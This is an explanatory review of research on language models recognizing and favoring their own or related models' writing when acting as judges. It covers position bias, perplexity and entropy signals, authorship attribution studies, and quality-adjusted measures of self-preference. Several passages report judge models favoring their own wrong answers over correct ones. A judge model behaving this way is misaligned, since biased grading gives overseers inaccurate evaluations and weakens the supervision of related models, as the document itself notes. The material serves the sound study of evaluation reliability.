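# Self-recognition and self-preference among language models of the same family

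## What do self-recognition, self-preference and "same family" mean?

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models to write answers, summaries and code, and increasingly to grade what other language models write, because human graders are slow and expensive. A model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, is a judge model, and the model that wrote the text is the candidate. The judge and candidate can be the same model or close relatives, which raises two questions about the grades. The first is whether a model can tell its own text from text by others better than chance (self-recognition), and the second is whether it rates its own text higher than equally good text by others (self-preference).

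Concern about such favoritism dates from 2023, when strong chatbots came into use as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the verdicts of model judges with those of humans on answers from six chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. But the judges also favored some other models, the data were limited, and Zheng and colleagues wrote that they could not determine whether the models were biased toward themselves. They added that a controlled test was hard to build because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng warned that because developers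 use models to train and supervise other models, a judge that is too lenient toward systems like itself would weaken that oversight.

### How a judge model works

The simplest method is to give the judge a question and one answer and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. The alternative is to give it two answers and ask which is better. Scoring needs only one call to the judge per answer, whereas the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. But Zheng and colleagues pointed out that scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Even so, GPT-4's judgments in their tests matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another.

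Pairwise comparison is subject to position bias, meaning the verdict depends partly on which answer comes first in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, on 80 questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when the same answer came second. When ChatGPT was the judge, it favored the second answer, and much more strongly than GPT-4 favored the first. Vicuna won 2.5% of those comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

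The bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. In that comparison, GPT-4 contradicted itself on 46.3% of the questions after the answers were swapped, but on only 5% when Vicuna faced Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker model. Studies of self-preference need pairs of equal quality, which are the pairs where order has the most influence. An experimenter who always put the judge's own text first could mistake a preference for the first answer for self-preference.

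The standard remedy is to run every comparison twice, once in each order. Wang and colleagues averaged the two results, while Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times and otherwise declared a tie. A judge that always picks the first answer gives its own answers a 50% win rate under the averaging rule and only ties under the stricter one, so it doesn't appear to favor itself under either.

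Newer models still need this precaution. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far each one's share of wins for one position was from one half. The deviation ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, and was 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Long texts seem to increase the bias. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that position hardly affected models that reason at length before answering multiple-choice questions. Position may affect judging more, since often neither answer is simply right. Norman and colleagues had predicted deviations below 0.05 for three reasoning judges, but only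 one met the prediction.

### Recognition without preference, and preference without recognition

Self-recognition and self-preference describe a model's behavior and do not imply self-awareness. "Self" means only that the model judging the text also produced it. To test recognition, an experimenter shows a model two texts and asks which one it wrote, or shows it one text and asks whether the model wrote it. To test preference, the experimenter asks which text is better, or asks for a score, without mentioning authorship.

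Self-recognition and self-preference can each occur without the other. A model could recognize its own summaries by their phrasing, yet split its votes evenly between them and other summaries when asked about quality. It could also prefer its own text without recognizing it. According to the review of earlier work in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues showed that judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so the text would score well even if the model couldn't identify the author.

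Careless tests can confuse self-recognition with self-preference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Davidson and colleagues in which models, asked to find their own answer, chose the answer they rated best. A strong model doing this would often choose its own text and so seem to recognize it.

Self-preference in the strict sense means that a judge favors its own text over another that is equally good. If a judge solves a problem correctly and then picks its own solution over a wrong one, its choice is simply correct. If it picks its own answer when the other is better, the self-preference is harmful because it leads to a wrong verdict.

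### Probability, perplexity and entropy

Predictability has a standard measure. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To see how well a finished text fits the model, one takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually appears, and averages these logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed:

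perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability per token)

Suppose a model gives probability 1/2 to each token of a short sentence. The mean log-probability is −0.69 and the perplexity is 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss at each token. If a different model gives each of the same tokens probability 1/4, the mean is −1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model, and a lower value means the text is more predictable to that model.

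Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities before the next token appears. It is 0.69 for two tokens with probability 1/2 each and 1.39 for four tokens with probability 1/4 each, the same numbers as above. The two measures differ when a model is confident and wrong. If it gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is low, about 0.33. But if the 10% token appears, it has a log-probability of −2.3, which corresponds to a perplexity of 10 for that token alone.

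A model writes by choosing tokens according to its own probabilities, so its text tends to have low perplexity under that model. Whether the text also has low perplexity under a related model depends on what the two models have in common.

### Base models, fine-tunes, teachers and students

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in two broad phases. Pretraining on a vast body of general text produces a base model, which can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from existing weights, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune.

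Sibling fine-tunes are models trained from the same base model. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two shorter stages on selected material and long documents. Post-training followed three routes. Olmo 3 Think was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct to give short, direct replies. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Olmo 3 RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Most of the computing time goes into the shared base, which took about 47 days for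 the 32-billion-parameter Think model, compared with about nine for post-training.

Sibling models can come from different developers, since anyone can fine-tune a base model whose weights are public. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how models on Hugging Face were derived from one another, at a time when the site hosted 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 descendants across five generations, many of them from outside contributors.

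A student model can also learn from a teacher model without inheriting its weights, by training on examples the teacher writes. In a closer form of this, called distillation from probabilities, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token, so it also learns about likely tokens that didn't appear in the text. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes smaller models trained this way from a larger one.

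### Four kinds of relatedness

Studies that ask whether models favor "their own family" often treat four different relations as one. When a model judges its own text, the judge and the candidate have the same weights and differ only in their instructions. Sibling fine-tunes share a base model but differ in their later training. Two sizes or versions of a model from one developer share a brand name and probably much of their data and training methods. A teacher model and its student share whatever the training examples passed on, and may come from different companies.

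The word "family" also has two meanings. Laufer and colleagues use it for a tree of models descended from one base model. In everyday use, and in what follows, a model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, whether or not they share a base. Two sizes of one named family usually have similar training but no common base. Developers commonly train each size from scratch, as *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) observes, and the Olmo 3 bases with 7 and 32 billion parameters come from separate pretraining runs.

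The smaller models of *Ministral 3* (2026), however, do inherit weights, because Mistral made them by cutting parts out of a larger model and then training what remained to match the larger model's probabilities. Google also used distillation to train the models in its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so they too learned from a teacher model.

Where weights are public, researchers can check directly whether one model descends from another. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measure the size of the weights in each layer as the square root of the sum of their squares. These numbers, in layer order, form a profile. The similarity of two models is the correlation between their profiles, averaged over several types of weight matrix, with 1 as a perfect match. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter profile to match the longer one.

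| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Lowest similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers | 27 | 0.032 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 (two generations from Alibaba) | 4 | 0.310 | 0.588 |
| Two sizes in one series | 10 | 0.451 | 0.930 |
| Base model and its fine-tune | 20 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

Every pair of models with a shared base was more similar than any pair of models of different sizes. Each shared-base pair consists of a parent and its fine-tune, but two fine-tunes this close to the same parent must also be close to each other.

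Similarity scores separate different sizes of one developer's model from unrelated models much less clearly. On average, two sizes in one series scored 0.650 and models from different developers scored 0.311, but the ranges overlap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was more similar to Mistral 7B, at 0.622, than Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B was to its own 14B version, at 0.522. The same-series scores were also fragile. When Chen and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights, the score for two sizes of Gemma fell from 0.617 to 0.029, while no shared-base score moved by more than 0.001. Ten pairs are a small sample, and models with similar weight profiles may not have similar writing or preferences. Still, these measurements show that it is unsafe to treat a shared name as evidence of a shared base.

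Teacher models have much less effect on such a comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on text from its teacher, the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, but its weights started out as those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it still matches that base at 0.999. A study would class it as a DeepSeek model if it sorted models by developer, but as a Qwen model if it sorted them by weights.

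## Can language models recognize their own writing?

Studies conflict on whether language models can recognize their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that several models could recognize their own summaries more often than chance, but other researchers soon found no consistent ability. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Models can distinguish their own text from human writing fairly easily, but have more trouble distinguishing it from another model's. Choosing between two texts is also a different problem from naming the author of one. Some researchers examine a model's internal calculations instead of its answer, which can contain information missing from the answer.

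### Picking the best answer

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, with a method based on the security questions used to verify customers' identities. Each model wrote questions whose answers were supposed to help it recognize itself. All ten models answered the questions without any hint of their purpose. Each model then saw a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own. The experimenters varied the order of the answers and removed any that named a model or company. One question asked the model to choose any entity and describe three of its unique attributes. This question has no correct answer, so a model that tends to make the same choices might recognize its own.

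When asked to pick its own answer from a pair, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. Blind guessing would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently could tell the two apart and usually mistook Opus's answer for its own. The other models also tended to pick the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was theirs, and the order roughly matched public rankings of ability, except for GPT-4. The pattern remained when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer the model preferred, without mentioning authorship. They concluded that the models were looking for the best answer, regardless of who had written it.

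Their statistical model makes the difficulty easy to see. It gives every answer a hidden score drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is 0 for other models' answers and X for the model's own, and the model picks the answer with the highest score. With two answers, the chance of picking one's own is

accuracy = Φ(X/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 88% corresponds to X ≈ 1.66 and one of 30% to X ≈ −0.74. The formula puts choices among two, three and five answers on one scale, and X is meant to measure the ability to recognize oneself. But a high-quality answer raises X just as well as a recognizable one does, and a negative ability makes little sense.

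Some models did recognize their own writing on selected questions, scoring above 90%. The answers to these questions often contained a telltale preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting. At most five of the ten models scored above 70% on any single question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

### Telling one's own text from human text

Results are more positive when the other author is human. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) studied the chat and base versions of a small model from Meta. Working from about 4,200 source texts, the models summarized news articles and Wikipedia passages or continued existing texts. In the paired task, a model saw its own text beside another author's, once in each order, and had to say which one it wrote. The chat model did better than chance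 at telling its own text from human text in all four datasets, and from other AI models' text in three.

Length explained part of this success. The chat model usually wrote more than the human authors, and it tended to pick the longer text as its own. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same number of characters, the model could still tell its text from human text, though less accurately in most cases. It largely lost the ability to tell its text from that of other chat models, probably because similar post-training gives chat models a similar style that differs from human writing.

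The base model's choices also followed length, but in the wrong direction: its own texts were longer, and it attributed the longer ones to someone else. It had detected a real difference between the two writers without identifying which one was itself. The chat model got the direction right, so Ackerman and Panickssery allow that its use of length could reflect real knowledge of how it writes rather than a mere shortcut.

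In a harder version of the test, the model saw one text and had to say whether it had written it. The score below is how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human text, so 50% is chance.

| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
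| Summaries and extracts from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of varied texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model's result on Wikipedia was not statistically distinguishable from chance, but the other three results were. Low perplexity would have been a good clue, since the model's own texts were more predictable to it than the human ones in every dataset. But its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity (at most 0.16), and usually in the wrong direction. In most comparisons, the model would have scored higher by choosing the more predictable text as its own.

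Ackerman and Panickssery searched the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, for what controls its answer. They took 290 pairs in which the model had judged both texts correctly and averaged the difference between its activations for its own text and for the human text. This average is a direction in the space of activations. Adding it in the middle layers made the model claim every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny every text. The direction also worked when the researchers applied it only to the text being read and not to the model's answer. It had little effect on an unrelated yes-or-no question, so it isn't just a tendency to agree. Changing the model's claims of authorship in this way doesn't make it better at recognizing its own writing.

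*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later extended the comparison with human text to 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model continued a 128-character opening, and the test paired its continuation with the original human one. In half of the task, the model had to identify which of two texts was its own. In the other half, it saw a sample from each author and had to match two new texts to those authors. A model can do this matching by comparing styles, without knowing which text is its own, so the combined score may overstate self-recognition.

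Three people made no mistakes on the task in a pilot. On most of the benchmark's abilities, the average model scored 22% to 46% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and self-recognition was not one of the two named exceptions. In a choice between two options, that range corresponds to 61–73% correct, well above the 50% expected by chance but well below the human score.

### Naming the author from a list

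Telling its own writing from human text is an easier test for a model, because it can succeed by noticing which text sounds like AI. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Know Thyself?* by using only text from models. Ten models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. The 20 prompts called for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts at each length in two ways. It answered yes or no to whether it had written the text, and it picked the author from a list of the ten models.

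In the yes-or-no task, nine out of ten texts came from someone else, so a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. These figures mostly reflect how often a model answered "yes". GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never did and therefore scored close to 90%, whereas GLM-4.5 answered "yes" for nearly half of the texts. The F1 score, which combines how many of its own texts a model finds with how many of its "yes" answers are right, was below 30% for all ten.

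With the list of names, accuracy was about 10–11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Models in the GPT and Claude families wrote 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones. Only five models named themselves on the short texts, and four on the long ones. GPT-4.1 named itself for all of its own texts, but it was also the most common guess for texts by others. Any model that always answered "GPT-4.1" would score 10%, because GPT-4.1 wrote a tenth of the texts. A fixed guessing habit would therefore produce scores near chance, so these scores don't show whether the texts were distinguishable.

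The models' written reasoning points to such habits. Several associated polished text with GPT and Claude, much as Davidson and colleagues had seen. In one case GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the writer because it supposedly had not been released yet. In another it leaned towards "no" on the grounds that claiming a text without certainty was unwise. Telling the models that one of the ten had written the text did not change the main results, and most models could correctly name their own family.

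### A signal in the next-token probabilities

A model may detect more than its answers show, so G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, also tested for recognition without asking the model about it. They gave a model a finished text and recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions at each position. The main comparison used five chat models from different developers: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each model answered the same 20 prompts, then processed all five models' answers, which were placed in the assistant's turn of the conversation.

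Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any others. Differences in how predictable the answers were cannot explain this, because if Llama's answers were the most predictable, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on them. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, given the same texts, had almost the same entropy on Llama's answers as on the others.

The effect grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The exponential of entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, so a drop of 0.1 nats is like choosing among 10% fewer tokens, and a drop of 0.4 nats is like choosing among a third fewer.

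The published stages of Olmo 3 show how the signal changed during post-training. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter model had no advantage on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had an advantage, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. When the text was in the user's part, or had no conversation format, the model had higher entropy on its own text than on text by other models. Preference tuning extended the advantage to all three formats, and reinforcement learning increased it.

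G. and Lindsey found it surprising that the first two of these stages were enough, since neither trains the model on its own fresh output, and they have only a tentative explanation. Part of it is a simple relation between the token a model has just read and its next prediction. Let H be the entropy before the token, S the token's surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability) and H′ the entropy afterwards. In their tests on Llama 3.1 70B, approximately

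(H′ − H)/H = a·(S − H)/H + β

where a and β are fitted constants. A token more surprising than the model expected makes the next prediction less certain, and an unsurprising one makes it more certain. When a model samples text from its own probabilities, S equals H on average, so the first term averages out to roughly zero. The constant β was also near zero for ordinary web text, so entropy stayed level. In the chat format β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers also shifted the model's activations towards its internal representation of high surprise, which raised its entropy, and towards low surprise, which lowered it.

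A model becomes more confident when a run of tokens matches its predictions, as its own writing tends to do. This mechanism does not require a concept of self. If it is the whole explanation, text from a closely related model with similar predictions should have a similar effect. The five-model comparison cannot test this because it includes no two models from the same developer.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether a model can report that part of its answer is not its own. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, but supplied the opening words "Haggis is" as if the model had written them. After it finished the answer, they asked whether someone had inserted the opening. Across five topics tested this way, the model gave probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had. The researchers then replaced the model's stored representation of the question with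 one from a prompt that did ask about haggis, so that the opening fitted the question. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The replacement worked even when it came after the full answer, just before the verdict. Its effect lay entirely outside the directions that represent surprise and entropy. The model's stated verdict therefore depends on a comparison between the question and the answer, while the entropy signal depends on something else. Two separate mechanisms would explain why Llama 3 8B's claims of authorship barely correlated with perplexity.

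### Reading authorship from activations

A trained classifier can find information about authorship in a model's activations that doesn't show up in the model's own answers. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) used 8,192 BBC articles that had human summaries and had four small models summarize them in one or two sentences. They fed each summary back to the model, averaged one layer's activations across the text, and trained a linear classifier to tell the model's summaries from the human ones. Given one summary of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly at least 98.6% of the time, even without the article.

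Perplexity did almost as well, scoring 97–99.7%, when the model was also given the article and the instructions. Without them, it fell to 47–52% for the three Llama models, close to guessing. It fell to 32% for Ministral 3 8B because the human summaries were more predictable to the model than its own. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that Ministral's training data included similar BBC text. A model therefore doesn't always predict its own writing best, especially without the prompt.

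Llama 3 8B scored only 61% when asked directly about the authorship of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, while the classifier scored above 99% using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is loose because the model versions differ and the classifier learned from thousands of labeled examples that the model never saw. The classifier learned only to separate a model from humans, so it might also accept summaries by a different model. Still, the activations clearly contain far more information about authorship than a small model's answer.

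Activations can also distinguish two copies of the same model if each copy is marked first. Ardoin and colleagues added a different random vector to each copy's activations while it wrote. A classifier then attributed whole texts by Llama 3.1 8B to the right copy with an F1 score of 99.1%. The mark is artificial, so the result concerns watermarking more than natural self-recognition.

### Which voices the Assistant claims

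A language model can write in many voices, which complicates the idea of its "own" text. Post-training gives a chat model a default character, usually called the Assistant, but an instruction such as "You are a pirate" changes how it writes. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under 22 such personas. G. then asked the model, both as the plain Assistant and under each persona, whether it had written the summaries.

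As the Assistant, the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own ordinary summaries, and close to zero for human summaries and famous texts. Among the personas, it gave 0.89 for the librarian's text and only 0.05 for the pirate's. The same weights had written both, so the low probability for the pirate's text was strictly wrong, and the model was recognizing a way of writing. It also attributed its own base model's summaries to itself, which is relevant to fine-tunes and related models.

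The Assistant was less likely to claim a persona's text as its own the further that persona's activations were from the Assistant's (a correlation of −0.88), and the more uncertain the Assistant was about the text compared with the persona that wrote it (−0.81). But low entropy, meaning high certainty about each next word, was not enough on its own for the model to claim a text. It had low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence and still denied having written them.

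Under a persona, the model usually claimed text written in that same voice, with an average probability of 0.78, but claims between different voices were often asymmetric. The pirate claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. For unusual characters like these, the best predictor of a claim was how much more certain the model was on the text as that character than as the Assistant. G. interprets this as an implicit comparison of two hypotheses, "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this", though the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. If the interpretation is right, a model's sense of which text is its own depends on the character that post-training created, and it might also claim text from other models with a similar Assistant.

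### What current models can do

The strongest models of late 2026 can often name the company whose model wrote a text, even without a list of options. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Five models read one text at a time, without web access or writing samples. Each had to list its observations and then name the developer, the model family and the exact model.

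| Model naming the author | Right developer, own developer's texts | Right developer, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right developer, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.7% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.7% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
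| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The high figures do not show how often the models wrongly named famous developers. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed almost every Claude text to Anthropic, but it also attributed many texts by smaller developers to Anthropic. Only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers and 39% of its "OpenAI" answers were right. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text, the same pattern that Bai and colleagues had found a year earlier.

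The three strongest models had no advantage in identifying their own developer's writing. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were slightly better at identifying OpenAI and Google texts than Anthropic ones, and Argon was better at identifying OpenAI and Anthropic texts than Google ones. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on OpenAI texts, but it answered "OpenAI" so often that it would have done so even without recognizing them.

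Opus 5.5 is the clearest case of a model judging its own text. It correctly attributed 83.8% of its own texts to Anthropic. Gemini 4 Argon, a competitor's model, did so for 95.9% of the same texts, and Fable 5.2 for 97.3%. Opus 5.5 did not identify the exact model behind any text by the 24 models released in 2026, including its own texts.

The reason is probably that a model's training data ends before its release, so it contains little or nothing of the model's own published writing. According to Desai and colleagues, success at naming the exact model that wrote a text depended on how long that model had been public. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025. Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of those texts, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. When the strongest models were wrong, they usually named an older model from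 the same developer.

The models' explanations describe recognizable styles. Claude puts spaces around its dashes and ends stories quietly, GPT hedges its claims and omits the comma before "and" in a list, and Gemini uses many adjectives and gives invented people stock names. A developer's models generally share these cues. The three strongest models also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that both companies trained models on Claude's outputs.

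Models seem to recognize their own writing through general knowledge of how different authors write, rather than special access to themselves. Fable 5.2 also named the human reviewer behind 55% of 15,136 anonymous, never-published reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. In a test of whether stories came from people or AI, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both did better on Sol's stories than on Opus's, so the models had no consistent advantage on their own writing.

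The new results differ from those of Bai and colleagues partly because models have improved and partly because the scoring is different. When Desai and colleagues asked models whether a human or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, and which had supplied its wording, GPT-4o from 2024 got both right for 27% of the texts, GPT-5.2 from 2025 for 59%, and Fable 5.2 for 91%. Bai and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it named the exact model, so attributing a GPT-5 text to GPT-4.1 was wrong. By that standard, Fable 5.2 scored 10.7%, almost the same as the models of 2025. Its task was harder, because there were 34 possible authors and it was not given a list of them. Always giving the same name would have scored about 3%. Still, most of the success of current models is in recognizing the developer.

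AI authorship remains difficult to recognize in highly constrained writing, at least for slightly older models. In *Who Wrote This Line?*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) had four models write some 20,000 poems in classical Chinese forms, which impose strict rules of length, tone and rhyme. The same four models then judged whether poems came from people or AI. GPT-4.1 identified only 5% of the AI poems, and the best of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2, identified 32%. The AI poems did differ measurably from human ones. Given one poem of each kind, a simple statistic based on how highly a small Qwen model ranked each token picked out the AI poem 86% of the time, and a classifier trained on such poems did so 95% of the time.

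### Three separate abilities

"Self-recognition" thus covers at least three abilities, and a model can have one without the others. A model can show an implicit signal, such as lower entropy on its own text, without stating who wrote the text or having a concept of authorship. This signal appears in large chat models and could influence their behavior, including their judgments of quality.

To pick its own text from a pair, a model must notice a difference between the two texts and know which one is its own. The base version of Llama 3 8B could tell the texts apart but couldn't identify its own. Chat models recognize their own text much more reliably when the other text is by a human than when it is by another chat model of similar quality.

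Naming a text's author without help requires knowledge of how particular authors write and what they are called. The best current models have this knowledge about the largest developers but very little of it about recent individual models, including themselves. Opus 5.5 usually recognizes its own text as Claude's but attributes it to an older Claude model. A judge model with that ability could favor its developer's models as a group, but it could not reliably distinguish its own text from theirs.

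## How strongly do judges favor their own answers once quality is accounted for?

Judges favor their own answers much less than raw figures suggest, though some models keep a clear bias on some tasks. A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons may be biased, or it may write better answers than its rivals. It may also be unable to solve the problem, so its verdict is partly a guess. To separate these explanations, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, and a way to tell favoritism from ordinary error.

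### Questions with a right answer

The simplest way to account for quality is to use tasks with an answer key. Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and a set of programming tasks checked by running the code (MBPP+). Each of the eleven judges, which came from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

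The informative cases are those in which exactly one of the two answers is right. For these, the researchers calculated two ratios:

justified share = (own answer picked and right) / (own answer picked)

harmful rate = (own answer picked but wrong) / (own answer wrong, other answer right)

They calculated each ratio separately for every opponent and then averaged over the seven opponents. These are the results for four of the judges on MATH500:

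| Judge | Picks its own answer, all problems | Justified share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

Models that solved more problems also picked their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on all three tasks. Most of this preference was justified. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B picked its own, its own was correct 97.3% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, which happened less often, it still picked its own 86.2% of the time. Across the 11 judges, stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to favor the wrong answers they gave. The trend was clear on MATH500 and MMLU and weaker on programming, and Llama 3.3 70B was an exception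 in mathematics.

The 86.2% average is less reliable than it looks because it gives all seven opponents equal weight. The rate was 100% against the five weakest, but those figures probably rest on very few problems, since a weak model rarely solves a problem that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong. Against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, the rates were 53.3% and 50.0%. The gap was wider on MMLU, where Qwen2.5 72B always picked its own wrong answer over a right one by Llama 3.2 1B, but did so only 20.7% of the time against GPT-4o. A very small model can choose the right option by luck and explain it badly, so a judge that doesn't know the answer might have good reason to prefer its own explanation.

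### Outside judges as a reference

Most of the tasks that people give to model judges have no answer key. For these, Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took the majority verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the measure of quality:

bias = (win rate the judge gives itself) − (win rate the outside judges give it)

In one of their comparisons, the choice of reference changes whether a model appears to favor itself. On general requests from a collection called AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The outside judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by their standard Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% on the same pairs, and compared with that figure Qwen would seem slightly biased toward its own answers.

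By this measure, larger models were less biased. Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points and the 14B version by only 2.1. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models favor their errors more, but the two measures count different things. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show that the difference in win rates has two parts:

bias = (share of pairs the judge should lose) × (how often it picks itself in those) − (share it should win) × (how often it fails to pick itself in those)

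Suppose a strong judge's own answer is better in 90% of its comparisons. The judge picks its own answer in 95% of the pairs where that answer is better and in 80% of those where it is worse. Its bias is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.035, or only 3.5 points, even though it usually picks its own answer when it shouldn't. Now suppose a weak judge's own answer is better in only 10% of its comparisons, and it decides each one by tossing a coin. Its bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40, or 40 points, even though it has no preference for its own answers. Qwen2.5 0.5B has a bias close to this.

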